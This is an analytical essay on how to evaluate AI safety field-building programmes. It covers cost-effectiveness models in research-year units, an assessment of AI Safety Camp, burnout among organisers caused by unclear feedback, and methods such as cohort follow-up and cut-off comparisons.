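QARYs per participant = *s* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *k*(*t*) d*t*

- *s* is the value of the person's role: 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student.
- *a* is their ability, where 1 is average.
- *h* is the amount of research they do in year *t*, and *r* is how relevant it is compared with adversarial robustness.
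- *p* is their productivity compared with their peak.
- *d* is a discount for later work, which falls by 20 per cent a year.
- *k* is the chance that they are still in AI research.

The benefit of a programme is the total QARYs with it minus the total without it. Dividing this by the cost in millions of dollars gives QARYs per $1 million.

The highest-scoring programme was a social event about AI safety at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which cost $5,200. To estimate its benefit, the Center for AI Safety first supposed that the event would raise the relevance of each attendee's research by 0.01 for the next 60 years. That is 0.6 QARYs each (60 × 0.01), or 180 for about 300 attendees. Many attendees were professors, whom the Center counts ten times as much as scientists, and this raised the total to 400. Replacing the 0.01 with the Center's actual guess, roughly 0.05, raised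 it to 2,100. The Center then discounted later work and allowed for people who leave research or are past their peak, which reduced the total to 150. At a cost of $5,200, that is about 29,000 QARYs per $1 million.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety, for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
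| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Comparison: fund a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Comparison: fund a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

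The social appears to be more than 70 times as cost-effective as the prize. Nearly all of its estimated value depends on a guess that one evening changes what people work on for the rest of their careers. The assumed change is too small to detect in attendees' later papers. If the true change were a tenth as large, the social would score 2,900, and if the event did not change attendees' research at all, it would score zero.

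Most of the prize's estimated long-term benefit depends on an equally small number, a rise of 0.1 in the average relevance of entrants' research. The prize was for work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model, and which the Center considered ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It assumed that entrants already spent half their research time on trojans and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. It then guessed that 2 per cent of their later research would move to trojans, which raises the average to 5.15 (0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10).

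The Center did not conclude that it should stop running prizes. Spending $1 million on socials would pay for about 190 of them, and the later ones would attract fewer new people. The Center presented the models as a starting point for discussion and said that many of the inputs were first guesses.

The low scores for student programmes depend heavily on the discount. An undergraduate might finish a PhD in eight years, and at a discount of 20 per cent a year, six research years then are worth one today. The Center discounts later research because early researchers can have an outsized influence on a small, fast-growing subject. But safety research may become more useful when there are more advanced models to study. If each later year were instead valued 20 per cent more than the one before, 0.23 research years in eight years' time would be worth one today. The two views differ by a factor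 of about 26, more than enough to put the student group above the prize.

Readers also objected to the comparisons with direct funding. Several couldn't see how paying one scientist for one year could produce 84 research years. The Center had imagined a scientist ten times as able as average who moves from irrelevant work to research on trojans, which gives 10 × 10 = 100 before discounting. One reader looked for this tenfold ability in the published code and found that every ability setting was equal to one.

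A more serious objection is that the comparison is unfair to direct funding. The Center assumed that a funded scientist stops doing relevant research as soon as the money runs out, while people who attend a party keep doing slightly more of it for decades. A year of paid work on trojans is surely more likely to have a lasting influence than an evening with people who study them. Including that influence would raise the scientist's score, but there is no good evidence on how much.

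These models are now mainly of historical interest, and no published model seems to have replaced them. In the discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Kidd mentions that Coefficient has done several detailed investigations of MATS, but Coefficient has not published them. Someone who works with the funding platform Manifund has attempted a very brief public estimate of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety organisations. The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an assessment with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, but no comparison group. So funders may have better estimates than they did in 2023, but outsiders can't check them.

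### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers to the field into small research teams, mostly online and part-time. Its organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to find out how many new researchers it had produced. Arb's Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from every camp and received 24 replies. They also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not those people had replied to the survey.

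| Evidence | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| 21 of 101 published on AI or AI safety for the first time after camp | 20.8% |
| 8 of 101 did so, had little research background and plausibly changed direction | 7.9% |
| 4 of 24 survey respondents considered the camp pivotal | 16.7% |
| The same 4 as a share of all 249 participants | 1.6% |

Holton and Yagudin preferred the 7.9 per cent figure and estimated that the camp turns 5 to 10 per cent of participants into researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. This seems reasonable, but it rests on only eight people. Even if Holton and Yagudin classified all eight correctly, chance alone would allow a true rate of about 4 to 15 per cent. Some of the eight may have been heading into the field anyway, since most people who apply to an AI safety camp are already interested in the subject. The count would also miss anyone the camp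 drew into policy or operations, because it relied on publications.

The cost per new researcher also depends on the budget. The organisers proposed to spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. Each new researcher would cost from $6,000, if the budget is small and 10 per cent of participants become researchers, to $60,000, if the budget is large and 5 per cent do. Holton and Yagudin emphasise a range of $12,000 to $30,000, which comes from pairing the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high one. There is no particular reason to expect those pairings, so the full range of $6,000 to $60,000 is a better guide.

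They compared this with the cost of funding an existing researcher, about $80,000 a year. Kidd objected that the two can't replace each other, because a new researcher still needs a salary and, above all, training and mentorship, which Kidd thought were scarcer than money. If so, the camp's low cost per person is weak evidence that the field could use more of its graduates. But Kidd also pointed out that several people had learned to lead research projects through the camp, which would help with the shortage of mentorship. The estimate leaves out this benefit.

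Holton later converted the camp's results into the Center's unit, the QARY. At ten QARYs and $30,000 per new researcher, the result was 333 QARYs per $1 million. Someone replied that with a 20 per cent discount, even an endless career is worth only five years. Holton then applied the discount, supposed that only half of the recruits became scientists, and got about 75. Holton added that a three-year delay before people started would halve that figure. Within a few comments, these revisions had lowered the estimate by almost nine-tenths without any new information about the camp.

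Both of Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, although Holton did the investigation independently. Even so, Thomas-Walters found that AI Safety Camp was the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd suspects it did so because it was struggling to raise money, while richer programmes had no need to. No newer public assessment has replaced it, and the camp has since changed. Its main programme grew from 32 participants in the fourth camp to 130 in the ninth, so the old rate may no longer apply.

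### Trials and admission thresholds

No one seems to have published a randomised trial of an AI safety field-building programme, or compared applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. Researchers have made that comparison for early-career science grants and for a startup accelerator, and the AI safety fellowships already have the application scores it requires.

The closest study Thomas-Walters could find is by Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), who surveyed attendees of EAGx events (regional effective altruism conferences) and compared how they changed over time with how a group of non-attendees changed. This is better than surveying attendees alone, because it allows for attendees being more committed to begin with. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since people may book a ticket when their interest is already growing. Results from a weekend conference are also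 a poor guide to the effects of a three-month fellowship with a mentor and a stipend.

### How large the effect might be

The evaluations agree that a substantial number of people now working on AI safety believe these programmes helped. Some of them had nothing to gain by saying so, and some could name the conversation or grant that changed their plans. It is unlikely that all of them are wrong, so field-building has very probably changed some people's careers.

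The two most informative estimates of the size of the effect are BlueDot's 6 per cent and the 8 per cent for AI Safety Camp. They are surprisingly close for different programmes, but this is only limited reassurance because both rely on someone judging from a person's earlier plans or publications what they would have done otherwise. Both could be too high, because interest in AI grew enormously after 2022 and the news might have drawn in some people with no plans to work on safety anyway. They could also be too low, as BlueDot didn't count people who already wanted an AI safety career but would have given up without the course.

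BlueDot's estimated effect is about a fifth of the number of participants who entered the field, and AI Safety Camp's is a little over a third. So there is no standard fraction by which to reduce a placement rate. A selective fellowship could do better than an introductory course because it offers more help, or worse because its fellows had better alternatives.

MATS, for example, spends $40,800 on each additional fellow. If 60 per cent of those fellows would not otherwise have entered the field, it pays $68,000 for each person it adds to the field. At 6 per cent, it pays $680,000, and most of its value would have to come from helping the other fellows start sooner or do better research.

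## What does slow and unclear feedback do to the people doing the work?

Even a careful evaluation of a whole programme can't show one organiser whether their own work over the past year did any good. This uncertainty probably adds to burnout among field-builders, but nobody seems to have tested this on them. In other occupations, researchers have linked poor feedback and low reward to burnout, and experiments have shown that people work harder after meeting someone who benefits from their work. These findings may also apply to field-builders, but that is an inference.

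### How it could lead to burnout

Field-building lacks a clear stopping point, partly because an organiser can't see whether the last conversation achieved anything. The goal of "reduce the risk from AI" is also very abstract. Real Good Center's *How To Avoid Do-Gooder Burnout* (2015) describes experiments by Melanie Rudd, Jennifer Aaker and Michael Norton on concrete and abstract goals for helping others, and recommends concrete goals to avoid burnout. But the experiments were about how happy people felt after helping someone, so they are only indirect evidence about burnout.

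Poor feedback can also weaken a person's sense of achievement. An organiser whose former students are all doing excellent research may still feel ineffective if none of them ever gets in touch. Since a sense of achieving little is one of the three dimensions of burnout, the claim that poor feedback contributes to burnout is partly true by definition. The more important question is whether poor feedback also leads to the other two dimensions, exhaustion and cynicism. It might do so if nobody recognises people's effort, or if their funding depends on numbers they don't believe in.

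### Feedback as part of a job

Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham's job characteristics model, from the 1970s, is a standard account of what makes a job motivating. Certain features of a job produce certain states of mind, which then affect motivation, satisfaction, the quality of the work, absence and turnover. O'Reilly publishes a textbook version with these links:

| Feature of the job | State of mind |
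|---|---|
| Skill variety, task identity (doing a whole piece of work) and task significance (its effect on other people) | The work feels meaningful |
| Autonomy | The person feels responsible for the results |
| Feedback | The person knows the results |

Field-building usually has plenty of variety, significance and autonomy. It is weaker on task identity, because an organiser handles only one part of someone's path into the field, and weakest on feedback. VIVA Pressbooks' *Job Design* illustrates low feedback with a salesperson who gives presentations and never hears whether the clients bought anything. A career adviser is in a similar position, but while the salesperson could call the clients to find out, the adviser's student may not know what made the difference.

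Hackman and Oldham combined the five features into one score:

Motivating potential = (variety + identity + significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Each feature gets a score from 1 to 7. A job that scores 6 on every feature has a total of 216 (6 × 6 × 6). If feedback falls to 2, the total falls to 72, even though the work is just as important.

The model fits field-building neatly, but VIVA Pressbooks notes that its link between feedback and performance is more disputed than the rest of it. Most later research also skipped the middle stage, which is about knowing your results. Behson, Eddy and Lorenzet could draw on only 13 studies that had investigated all three stages. The model gives good reason to suspect that missing feedback matters, but its formula shouldn't be used to calculate how much.

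*Job Burnout* (Maslach, Schaufeli and Leiter, 2001), a review of the research, found that a lack of feedback was consistently related to all three dimensions of burnout, including exhaustion and cynicism. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the claim. But feedback at work often comes from a manager. An organiser could hear a great deal about how well they ran a retreat while learning nothing about what it achieved, and it isn't clear which kind of feedback protects people.

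### Meeting someone the work has helped

The psychologist Adam Grant has run the best-known experiments on showing people the results of their work. *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) studied 39 paid callers who raised money for a university. Some of the donations funded scholarships, but the callers never met the students who received them.

Seventeen callers read a letter from a scholarship student and then spent about five minutes asking him questions. Twelve others read the letter and discussed it among themselves, and ten carried on as usual. The researchers recorded each caller's results for one week before the experiment and again for one week, a month after it.

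| Group | Average minutes on the phone | Average money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Met the student | 108 before, 261 after | $186 before, $503 after |
| Only read the letter | 143 before, 147 after | $252 before, $254 after |
| Neither | 120 before, 179 after | $232 before, $261 after |

Callers who met the student spent 142 per cent more time on the phone than before and raised 171 per cent more money. They then outperformed the other two groups combined by about one standard deviation on both measures, a very large effect for a ten-minute meeting.

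The true effect may be smaller than reported. The groups were tiny, and the callers who met the student were those who happened to be on shift when he was in the office. They also started with the lowest figures, so they had the most room to improve. Callers who did nothing special increased their phone time by half, and the difference between the two groups' increases was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

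The general finding has held up better than the exact numbers. In a laboratory experiment with 30 students, those who had chatted with the supposed author of some job application letters spent 31 minutes improving them, while the rest spent 24. The difference seemed to come from a stronger sense of helping him. In another experiment, with 122 students, he didn't speak to them, and seeing him made more difference when he needed the job to stay in college than when he wanted spending money. *The significance of task significance* (2008) reports further field experiments, in which emphasising how much the work mattered improved the performance of fundraising callers and made lifeguards more dedicated and helpful.

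Independent support also comes from an experiment in which Nicola Bellé asked 90 nurses at an Italian public hospital to assemble surgical kits for an international aid project. *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Public Service Motivation and Job Performance* reports that contact with beneficiaries increased the nurses' persistence, output, productivity and vigilance, especially among those already strongly motivated by public service.

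The callers already knew that donations paid for scholarships, so the student confirmed something nobody doubted. Field-builders don't have that certainty, because a grateful fellow can't confirm that they would have stayed out of AI safety without the fellowship. But Grant and colleagues point out that the callers heard about what the whole organisation had done, not about the results of their own calls. People may therefore be encouraged by a result without proof that they personally caused it. If so, meeting alumni could improve a fellowship manager's morale even when it is useless as evidence of impact.

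The experiments also measured effort, and people can work harder without being less burned out. An organiser who already finds it hard to stop might respond to a moving conversation with a former student by taking on more work.

### Whether a sense of impact prevents exhaustion

Grant and Sonnentag (2010), in *Doing good buffers against feeling bad*, come closer to testing the claim about burnout. They asked 82 professional fundraisers and 215 employees of a public sanitation plant how much they felt their work benefited other people. Those with a stronger sense of impact were slightly less exhausted. The correlation was −0.28 among the fundraisers and −0.19 at the plant, so a sense of impact accounted for about 8 per cent and 4 per cent of the variation in exhaustion, respectively.

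Once Grant and Sonnentag took account of how much people enjoyed the work and what they thought of themselves, a sense of impact no longer predicted exhaustion on its own. But it did seem to soften the effects of other problems. Fundraisers who didn't enjoy their daily tasks were more exhausted only if they had a weaker sense of impact. The results were similar for people with a low opinion of themselves.

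Unclear feedback may do the most harm to field-builders who already dislike the daily work or doubt their ability. That could be a lot of people, since 60 per cent of respondents in Greenberg's survey of people in high-impact work reported imposter syndrome.

Grant and Sonnentag surveyed people only once, and acknowledge that exhaustion may make people feel less useful. The fundraisers gave their impact an average score of 6.3 out of 7, so the study included hardly anyone who thought their work was pointless. Neither survey asked how certain people were, and a field-builder can believe their work is worth trying but have no idea whether it has succeeded.

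Some field-builders may also fear they have done harm, for example by helping a talented student towards a job that makes AI more powerful. Grant and Sonnentag cite Grant and Campbell's *Doing good, doing harm, being well and burning out* (2007) as initial evidence that feeling they have helped people protects workers from the exhaustion that comes with harming others. If so, a field-builder who can't clearly see either the good or the harm they do may lack that protection.

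Telling people about their impact seems to help at least a little. Vogel and Willems (2020), in *The Effects of Making Public Service Employees Aware*, ran three preregistered experiments and found that briefly reminding public employees of the good their jobs do can improve their well-being and make them more inclined to stay. The reminders worked best when they concerned society as a whole. But *When More can Mean Less*, which describes a field experiment at a social enterprise with low-paid staff, suggests that publicising beneficiaries' successes could backfire if staff compare themselves unfavourably with the people they have helped. An organiser living on a small stipend might similarly have mixed feelings about a former student's higher salary.

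### Effort without reward

The central claim of the sociologist Johannes Siegrist's effort-reward imbalance model, according to *Reviewing the effort-reward imbalance model*, is that high effort and low reward at work together produce lasting strain. Siegrist counts three types of reward: pay, status (promotion and job security) and esteem.

The standard questionnaire has six statements about effort and 11 about reward, each scored from 1 to 5. Researchers compare the two totals, adjusting for the different numbers of statements:

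Imbalance = effort total ÷ (reward total × 6/11)

An imbalance score above 1 means more effort than reward. An organiser who averages 4 on effort and 3 on reward has a score of 1.33.

The evidence linking low reward to exhaustion is fairly good. Aronsson, Theorell and colleagues found in *A systematic review including meta-analysis of work environment and burnout symptoms* that low reward increased the risk of developing exhaustion. Among 1,505 healthcare workers in China, both exhaustion and cynicism were higher in people with a greater imbalance between effort and reward. However, Aronsson and colleagues note that many studies measure only exhaustion and leave out cynicism and personal accomplishment. Personal accomplishment, the dimension of burnout most obviously connected to feedback, is therefore one of the less studied.

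Work with invisible results tends to earn little esteem and can go unpaid. One person who has watched several effective altruism community builders get into difficulty says that newcomers take on a lot of unpaid work because they assume funders will see its value later. Larger organisations ask them to recommend candidates or give career advice, which can look like an implicit promise of funding. This person has seen this happen particularly to people in low- and middle-income countries, where those organisations have no staff.

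Siegrist's model also includes overcommitment, a tendency to put too much into work and find it hard to withdraw. One statement in the questionnaire, which Uniklinik Düsseldorf hosts, is about still having work on your mind when you go to bed. Siegrist treats overcommitment mainly as a personal trait, but in field-building it could equally come from a job that gives no sign of when you have done enough. A questionnaire would not show which was the cause.

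### A grant report in Barcelona

A community builder who spent eight months with EA Barcelona, the city's effective altruism group, published an account in 2026 of working with unclear feedback. They thought most of the work happened between events, in one-to-one conversations and introductions that attendance figures would not capture.

The builder was advised to spend no more than three hours on the group's grant report, but spent far longer because they wanted the reader to understand people's gradual changes of direction. In a friendly call afterward, the evaluator mentioned, almost as a side note, that their way of assessing community-building grants probably wasn't the right one. The builder appreciated the honesty, but couldn't stop thinking about having worked for months to meet a standard that the evaluator didn't trust.

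The group had also asked its funders what would make the work stronger and what it was missing, but the answer was too vague to use. The builder thinks clear feedback would have made more difference than extra money or training. They wanted to know what a thriving group looks like at that stage, what theirs was doing well, and where it could improve.

Their larger fear is that funders support the communities that are easiest to assess and mistake them for the best. They suggest that these are often the communities that are highly structured, recently funded and most willing to aim for results they can report. Slower work based on relationships would then lose its funding even if it did more good.

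The builder gives several examples of results that would not show up in a spreadsheet. One person came quietly to a talk on AI governance and two years later had narrowed her options to three high-impact careers. An exchange student attended events for a semester, went home and later influenced an employer to give €12,000 to effective charities. Another person arrived unsure how to contribute and later helped lead the first national retreat.

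The example spans two years, but the builder had been in the job for eight months, so part of it must have happened before they started. This problem is common when feedback is slow. An organiser who leaves after a year will miss most of the results of their work, and the thanks may go to their successor.

The account is good evidence that feedback can be poor and that this can be demoralising, but the builder doesn't say they burned out. It is also about effective altruism groups, and the builder thinks funders treat AI safety differently. Uncertain grants are a common complaint elsewhere, though. KBF Canada's *Addressing burnout* describes 60 leaders of social change organisations who joined a well-being programme. Most arrived feeling burned out, and they blamed endless funding rounds, bureaucracy, travel and constantly managing people. People who join such a programme are likely to be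 unusually tired, so this doesn't show how often funding rounds cause burnout.

### The funder's side

The Barcelona builder accepts that funders have limited money and are trying to find the work that does the most good. If a funder supported every group that had moving stories but no measurable results, some of its money would go to groups that achieved nothing. The woman at the governance talk, for example, might have found the same careers through a website instead.

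Some colleagues asked whether the group had any model of the difference that extra community building makes. The work was compared to a janitor's, whose contribution becomes obvious when the building gets dirty. The community builder replied that people in the role create things that wouldn't otherwise exist, but admitted to having no clear answer about how to measure this. A funder could reasonably find that unsatisfying, because work that nobody can show to be useful might still be worthwhile but might also waste money and a capable person's time.

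The funder may not have been able to give better feedback. To say what a thriving group looks like after eight months, it would need to know which early signs predict later results, and little is known about that. A confident answer might have made the builder feel better but sent them in the wrong direction. The funder could still have been clearer about how it makes decisions, since it presumably knew what it had looked at, even if it doubted that this was the right evidence.

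### When the numbers change the work

People who depend on a proxy measure have a reason to improve it even if the outcome doesn't improve. Field-builders therefore often favour newcomers over people already involved, because newcomers are easy to count.

Suppose a funder counts sign-ups for an introductory course. An hour at a university stall brings two sign-ups, and one sign-up in 1,000 leads to a career in AI safety that would not have happened otherwise. An hour spent helping an existing member with a job application brings no sign-ups, but raises their chance of such a career by 0.4 percentage points. The organiser moves five hours a week from helping members to the stall for a 30-week academic year. The group's annual report shows 300 more sign-ups, which lead to an expected 0.3 careers, but the 150 hours of help would have led to 0.6, so the group has done less good overall.

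These numbers are invented, and different ones would make the stall the better choice. Counting newcomers can also correct a bias towards existing members, who are often the organiser's friends, because helping them is more pleasant than running a stall. But the organiser will be rewarded for moving to the stall whether or not it is the better choice.

Other proxies have similar effects. A fellowship can raise its placement rate by admitting people who were about to get jobs anyway. If organisations compete for credit, a career adviser has less reason to send a student to someone better qualified to help. No published study seems to show how often field-builders do these things.

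Chasing a number may also be bad for the person doing it. An organiser who thinks a member needs help, but goes to the stall because the grant depends on it, has reason to become cynical about the job. The nearest evidence is in *Impact, Interrupted*, for which Nielsen, Sharma and Goering asked alumni of an American university whether their employers prevented them from doing more good through their work. A year later, 114 of the 786 people whose employment the researchers could establish had left their jobs voluntarily. Those who felt more held back were a little more likely to have left (a correlation of 0.13). They were also more likely to feel that their employer had not kept its promises to its cause, particularly if they had a lot of contact with the people they were trying to help.

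The link was weak, only 2 per cent of those invited joined the sample, and the researchers didn't measure burnout. In a separate pilot survey of 324 people, feeling held back had almost no correlation with feeling useful (0.01). Somebody can see that their work helps and still resent being kept from doing more, and more thank-you letters from former students probably wouldn't solve that problem.

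Linking rewards to visible results may also weaken motivation. *Performance-Related Pay and the Crowding Out of Motivation in the Public Sector* (Belle, 2015) reports a randomised experiment in which performance pay improved Italian nurses' work more when it was kept secret than when it was disclosed. The gap was wider among nurses who had met someone who benefited from the work. Grants differ from bonuses, and the experiment measured performance rather than burnout, but field-builders often announce their grants publicly, and many spend all day with the people they are trying to help.

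## How can progress be judged before the final outcomes arrive?

Field-builders have to decide each year whether to continue a programme. They can't wait for the final outcome, because fields often take decades to grow, but any number they use to judge the programme sooner may distort their work.

### How long fields take

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser looked at how several young fields had grown or failed to grow. He did the research for Coefficient Giving and chose cases partly because they resembled early research on the risks of advanced AI.

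| Field | Beginning | What it had achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Bioethics in the US | 1960s | In 1972 no medical school that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84% did |
| Law and economics | 1940s | Part of mainstream academic law by the 1980s |
| Neoliberalism | A meeting of 26 people in 1938 | The dominant economic view in the US and UK by 1980 |
| Cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) | 1960s | About 250 people frozen in some 50 years |

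It is hard to credit any one funder with these successes. Philanthropists and other early funders gave bioethics perhaps $10 million to $20 million by the end of the 1970s, and Muehlhauser's impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without them. But the Rockefeller Foundation, the Kennedy Foundation and a government agency all paid for parts of it. Heart transplants and research scandals had also created demand for ethical advice, which American doctors mostly didn't want to give. Neoliberalism benefited from the economic troubles of the 1970s and from rich supporters who stood to gain from its policies.

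Early signs of success can also be misleading. Advocates of cryonics won a lot of media attention before they had done much science, so a funder who counted newspaper articles would have thought cryonics was doing well. But this annoyed the biologists who studied freezing, and by one cryonicist's account those biologists kept the advocates out of their professional societies.

The conservative legal movement in the US gives a better example of judging progress early. In a 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation, one of the movement's funders, Michael Horowitz criticised activities that were easy to measure but ineffective, such as submitting written arguments in other people's court cases. He recommended competing for ideas and people at universities instead. By the 1990s several foundations had moved their money accordingly, and the movement did much better.

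Muehlhauser studied only bioethics in any depth and calls the other accounts rough impressions. The accounts are still a good reason not to close a three-year-old group just because the world looks no safer, but they don't justify funding it for 40 years without any checks.

### Deciding in advance what should happen

A theory of change is a written account of how a programme's activities should lead to its intended result. Organisers list the steps in between, explain why each should lead to the next, and choose something they could observe at each step by a certain date. They should also write down in advance which results would make them change or stop the programme, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away.

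For a university group's introductory course, the plan might look like this:

| Time since the course | What should be visible | What would count against the course |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Some students have done something unprompted, such as applying for a research project | Hardly anyone has, apart from those who already planned a career in AI safety |
| One year | Several have finished a project that someone outside the group finds useful | Students who wanted to take the course but couldn't have done just as much |
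| Three years | Some have worked in AI safety for at least a year | Nobody has, or those who have all held the same plans before the course |

The choice of indicator can determine the result of an evaluation. The Center for AI Safety preferred to count research years rather than estimate the risk of catastrophe, partly because evidence about researchers arrives sooner. But that measure assigns no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so a group that sent its best students into government would look like a failure.

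Forecasts make a theory of change easier to prove wrong. Before a fellowship begins, its staff and an outsider can each estimate the chance that an applicant will be working in AI safety 18 months later, with and without a place. They can later check the "without" forecasts only for the applicants the fellowship rejected.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 40 rejected fellowship applicants a 30 per cent chance of entering the field, and so expects 12 to do so. If 20 do, the forecaster has underestimated how likely applicants are to enter the field without the fellowship, and has probably overestimated how much it helped the people it accepted.

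Forecasting only works if nobody can adjust the definitions later. One commenter on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* recommended publishing the outcome definitions and the planned analysis, with a timestamp, before anyone sees the data. The same commenter wanted the person who classifies the outcomes not to know who had taken part. That would help a lot with a phrase like "working in AI safety", which is easy to interpret generously. Staff can still cheat by forecasting so little that they are bound to succeed, so an outsider should forecast too.

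### Building a case for a contribution

Contribution analysis is a way of investigating whether a programme helped to cause a result when an experiment isn't practical. The evaluator John Mayne introduced it in 1999, and Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, gives a short guide. Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, describe the steps roughly as follows:

1. Ask a specific question, such as whether a retreat helped a student become a researcher.
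2. Write a theory of change that would explain how it did.
3. Gather the existing evidence for each link.
4. Write the story that the evidence supports, and list its weaknesses and rival explanations.
5. Look for new evidence where the story is weakest.
6. Revise the story, and go back to step 4 if necessary.

The evidence for the retreat might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Effect on the claim | Strength |
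|---|---|---|---|
| The student met a mentor through the retreat | An organiser's email introducing them two days later | Supports it | Strong |
| The mentor helped the student get a fellowship | An interview with the mentor | Supports it | Medium |
| The student would have applied anyway (rival explanation) | A draft application from the month before the retreat | Supports it | Strong |

Dates are especially useful for testing rival explanations. ARENA, for example, could tell that it had not caused six of its participants' job offers because the offers had arrived before the course began.

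Mayne came to think of a programme as one part of a package of causes. The retreat, the mentor and a stipend may together have been enough to produce a researcher, although the retreat alone wasn't, and another package might also have worked. This analysis can support the claim that the retreat helped, but it can't easily show how much, which funders usually want to know. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide from an evaluation consultancy, advises against using the method to answer questions about return on investment or to establish attribution. Mayne and others later tried scoring the importance of different causes, but the scores still depend on judgement.

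The method also takes a lot of work. Nielsen and Lemire quote two experienced users who could not promise to analyze more than a few causal questions rigorously. A fellowship should therefore study a few alumni chosen at random, including some who left the field. If it studies only its most successful alumni, it will nearly always find a story in which it played an important part.

### Following everyone who applied

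Cohort follow-up means looking up everybody from an intake at fixed dates, whether or not they finished the programme or answer its emails. The organisers keep one list of all applicants, record what each is doing after, say, 6, 18 and 36 months, and publish how many they couldn't find. Drop-outs should be counted in the total so that a course can't improve its placement rate by losing students.

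Rejected applicants should be on the list too. They were probably weaker to begin with, so comparing them with participants will usually make the programme look more effective than it is. If participants still do hardly any better, the programme probably isn't adding much, unless many of the rejected applicants found equally good help elsewhere.

Most of this information is on public profiles. One commenter on the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to fill in a survey. Paying 330 people would cost $16,500, less than half of what MATS spends on one additional fellow. Thomas-Walters points out that people supplied their applications for a different purpose, so a programme needs either new consent or a documented legal justification to use them for research. In future, it could ask for consent with a checkbox on the application form.

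Informal impressions are a poor substitute for a list of who applied and who later became involved. In the discussion of *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, an organiser of the group knew of only about three people who had become involved after being rejected from its introductory programme. The number could be small because the programme mattered a great deal, or because rejection put people off. The group had also rejected very few people in some rounds, so not many could have become involved later.

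### Asking people what they would have done

An outside interviewer can ask participants what they would have done without the programme. They may be more honest with someone who didn't fund them, but their answers are still guesses.

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) compared participants' opinions of three American employment programmes with impacts estimated from experiments in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*. They found essentially no relationship in two of the programmes and a modest one in the third, perhaps because its survey worded the question differently. Participants seemed to rely on rough clues, such as how well they were doing afterwards. A fellow with a good job might similarly credit the fellowship even if it made no difference.

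*Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* (McKenzie, 2018) found that the winners of a business plan competition, who received $50,000 on average, overestimated how much winning had helped their firms survive and grow. Their answers also couldn't be used to tell which groups had benefited most. But in a study of grants and training for young people in Africa, Jakiela and coauthors found that participants had remarkably accurate beliefs about how the programmes affected their choice of occupation.

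Participants may be better at judging whether they would have entered an occupation without a programme than how much more they achieved in it because of the programme. That would be encouraging for fellowships, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on. Interviewers should at least ask concrete questions, such as which other offers a fellow had and how they would have supported themselves otherwise. Asking applicants about their plans before they hear the decision is better still, because gratitude to the programme can't yet influence their answers.

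Employers can help estimate displacement. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied. Managers can answer in a few minutes at that point, but a year later they may have forgotten the other candidates.

### Cut-offs and lotteries

The best comparison is between people who were almost the same when they applied. One way to make it is to compare applicants who scored just above the admission line with those just below, which researchers call a regression discontinuity design. Another is to accept the clearly strongest applicants, reject the clearly weakest, and draw lots among the rest for the remaining places.

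Both designs estimate the effect of an offer on borderline applicants. That estimate is useful for deciding whether to admit 70 people or 60, but it isn't enough to decide whether the programme should exist, because the effect on its best fellows could be larger or smaller.

A fellowship shouldn't treat a later grant as proof that someone is doing better research, because studies of science funding show that results depend heavily on which outcome is measured. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a competition whose narrow winners later gathered more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost. This was partly because the losers stopped competing, so the gap reflects the discouragement of rejection as well as the benefit of winning. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that British award winners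 later received more research income but did no better overall on other academic measures, although women who won gained in citations and influence.

Judgments of progress also depend on when they are made. *Early-career setback and future career impact* followed applicants to the US National Institutes of Health for ten years. Those who narrowly missed a grant received $0.29 million less from the agency over the first five years than those who narrowly won one, but the gap disappeared in the next five, and they went on to perform better than the narrow winners.

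A cut-off comparison also requires a programme to admit people roughly in order of their scores. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* warns that the design has limitations if funders skip several well-rated applications in favour of others that fit their priorities. MATS lets mentors choose their own fellows, and according to the unsigned analysis of its apparently internal data, it did not review applications centrally until its summer 2026 cohort. Earlier cohorts may therefore have no single cut-off to study.

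The larger problem is the number of people needed. In a cut-off comparison, everyone with a place also has a higher score, so it is hard to separate the effect of the place from the ability that the score measures. The World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations* gives a simple formula for how many times more people this requires than a lottery:

Multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

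Here *ρ* is the correlation between having a place and the application score. The multiplier is 2.75 if scores follow a bell curve around the cut-off and 4 if they are evenly spread. It may be higher still in practice, because evaluators often discard applicants far from the cut-off. Deke and Dragoset (2012), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, found multipliers of 9 to 17 using data from four education studies.

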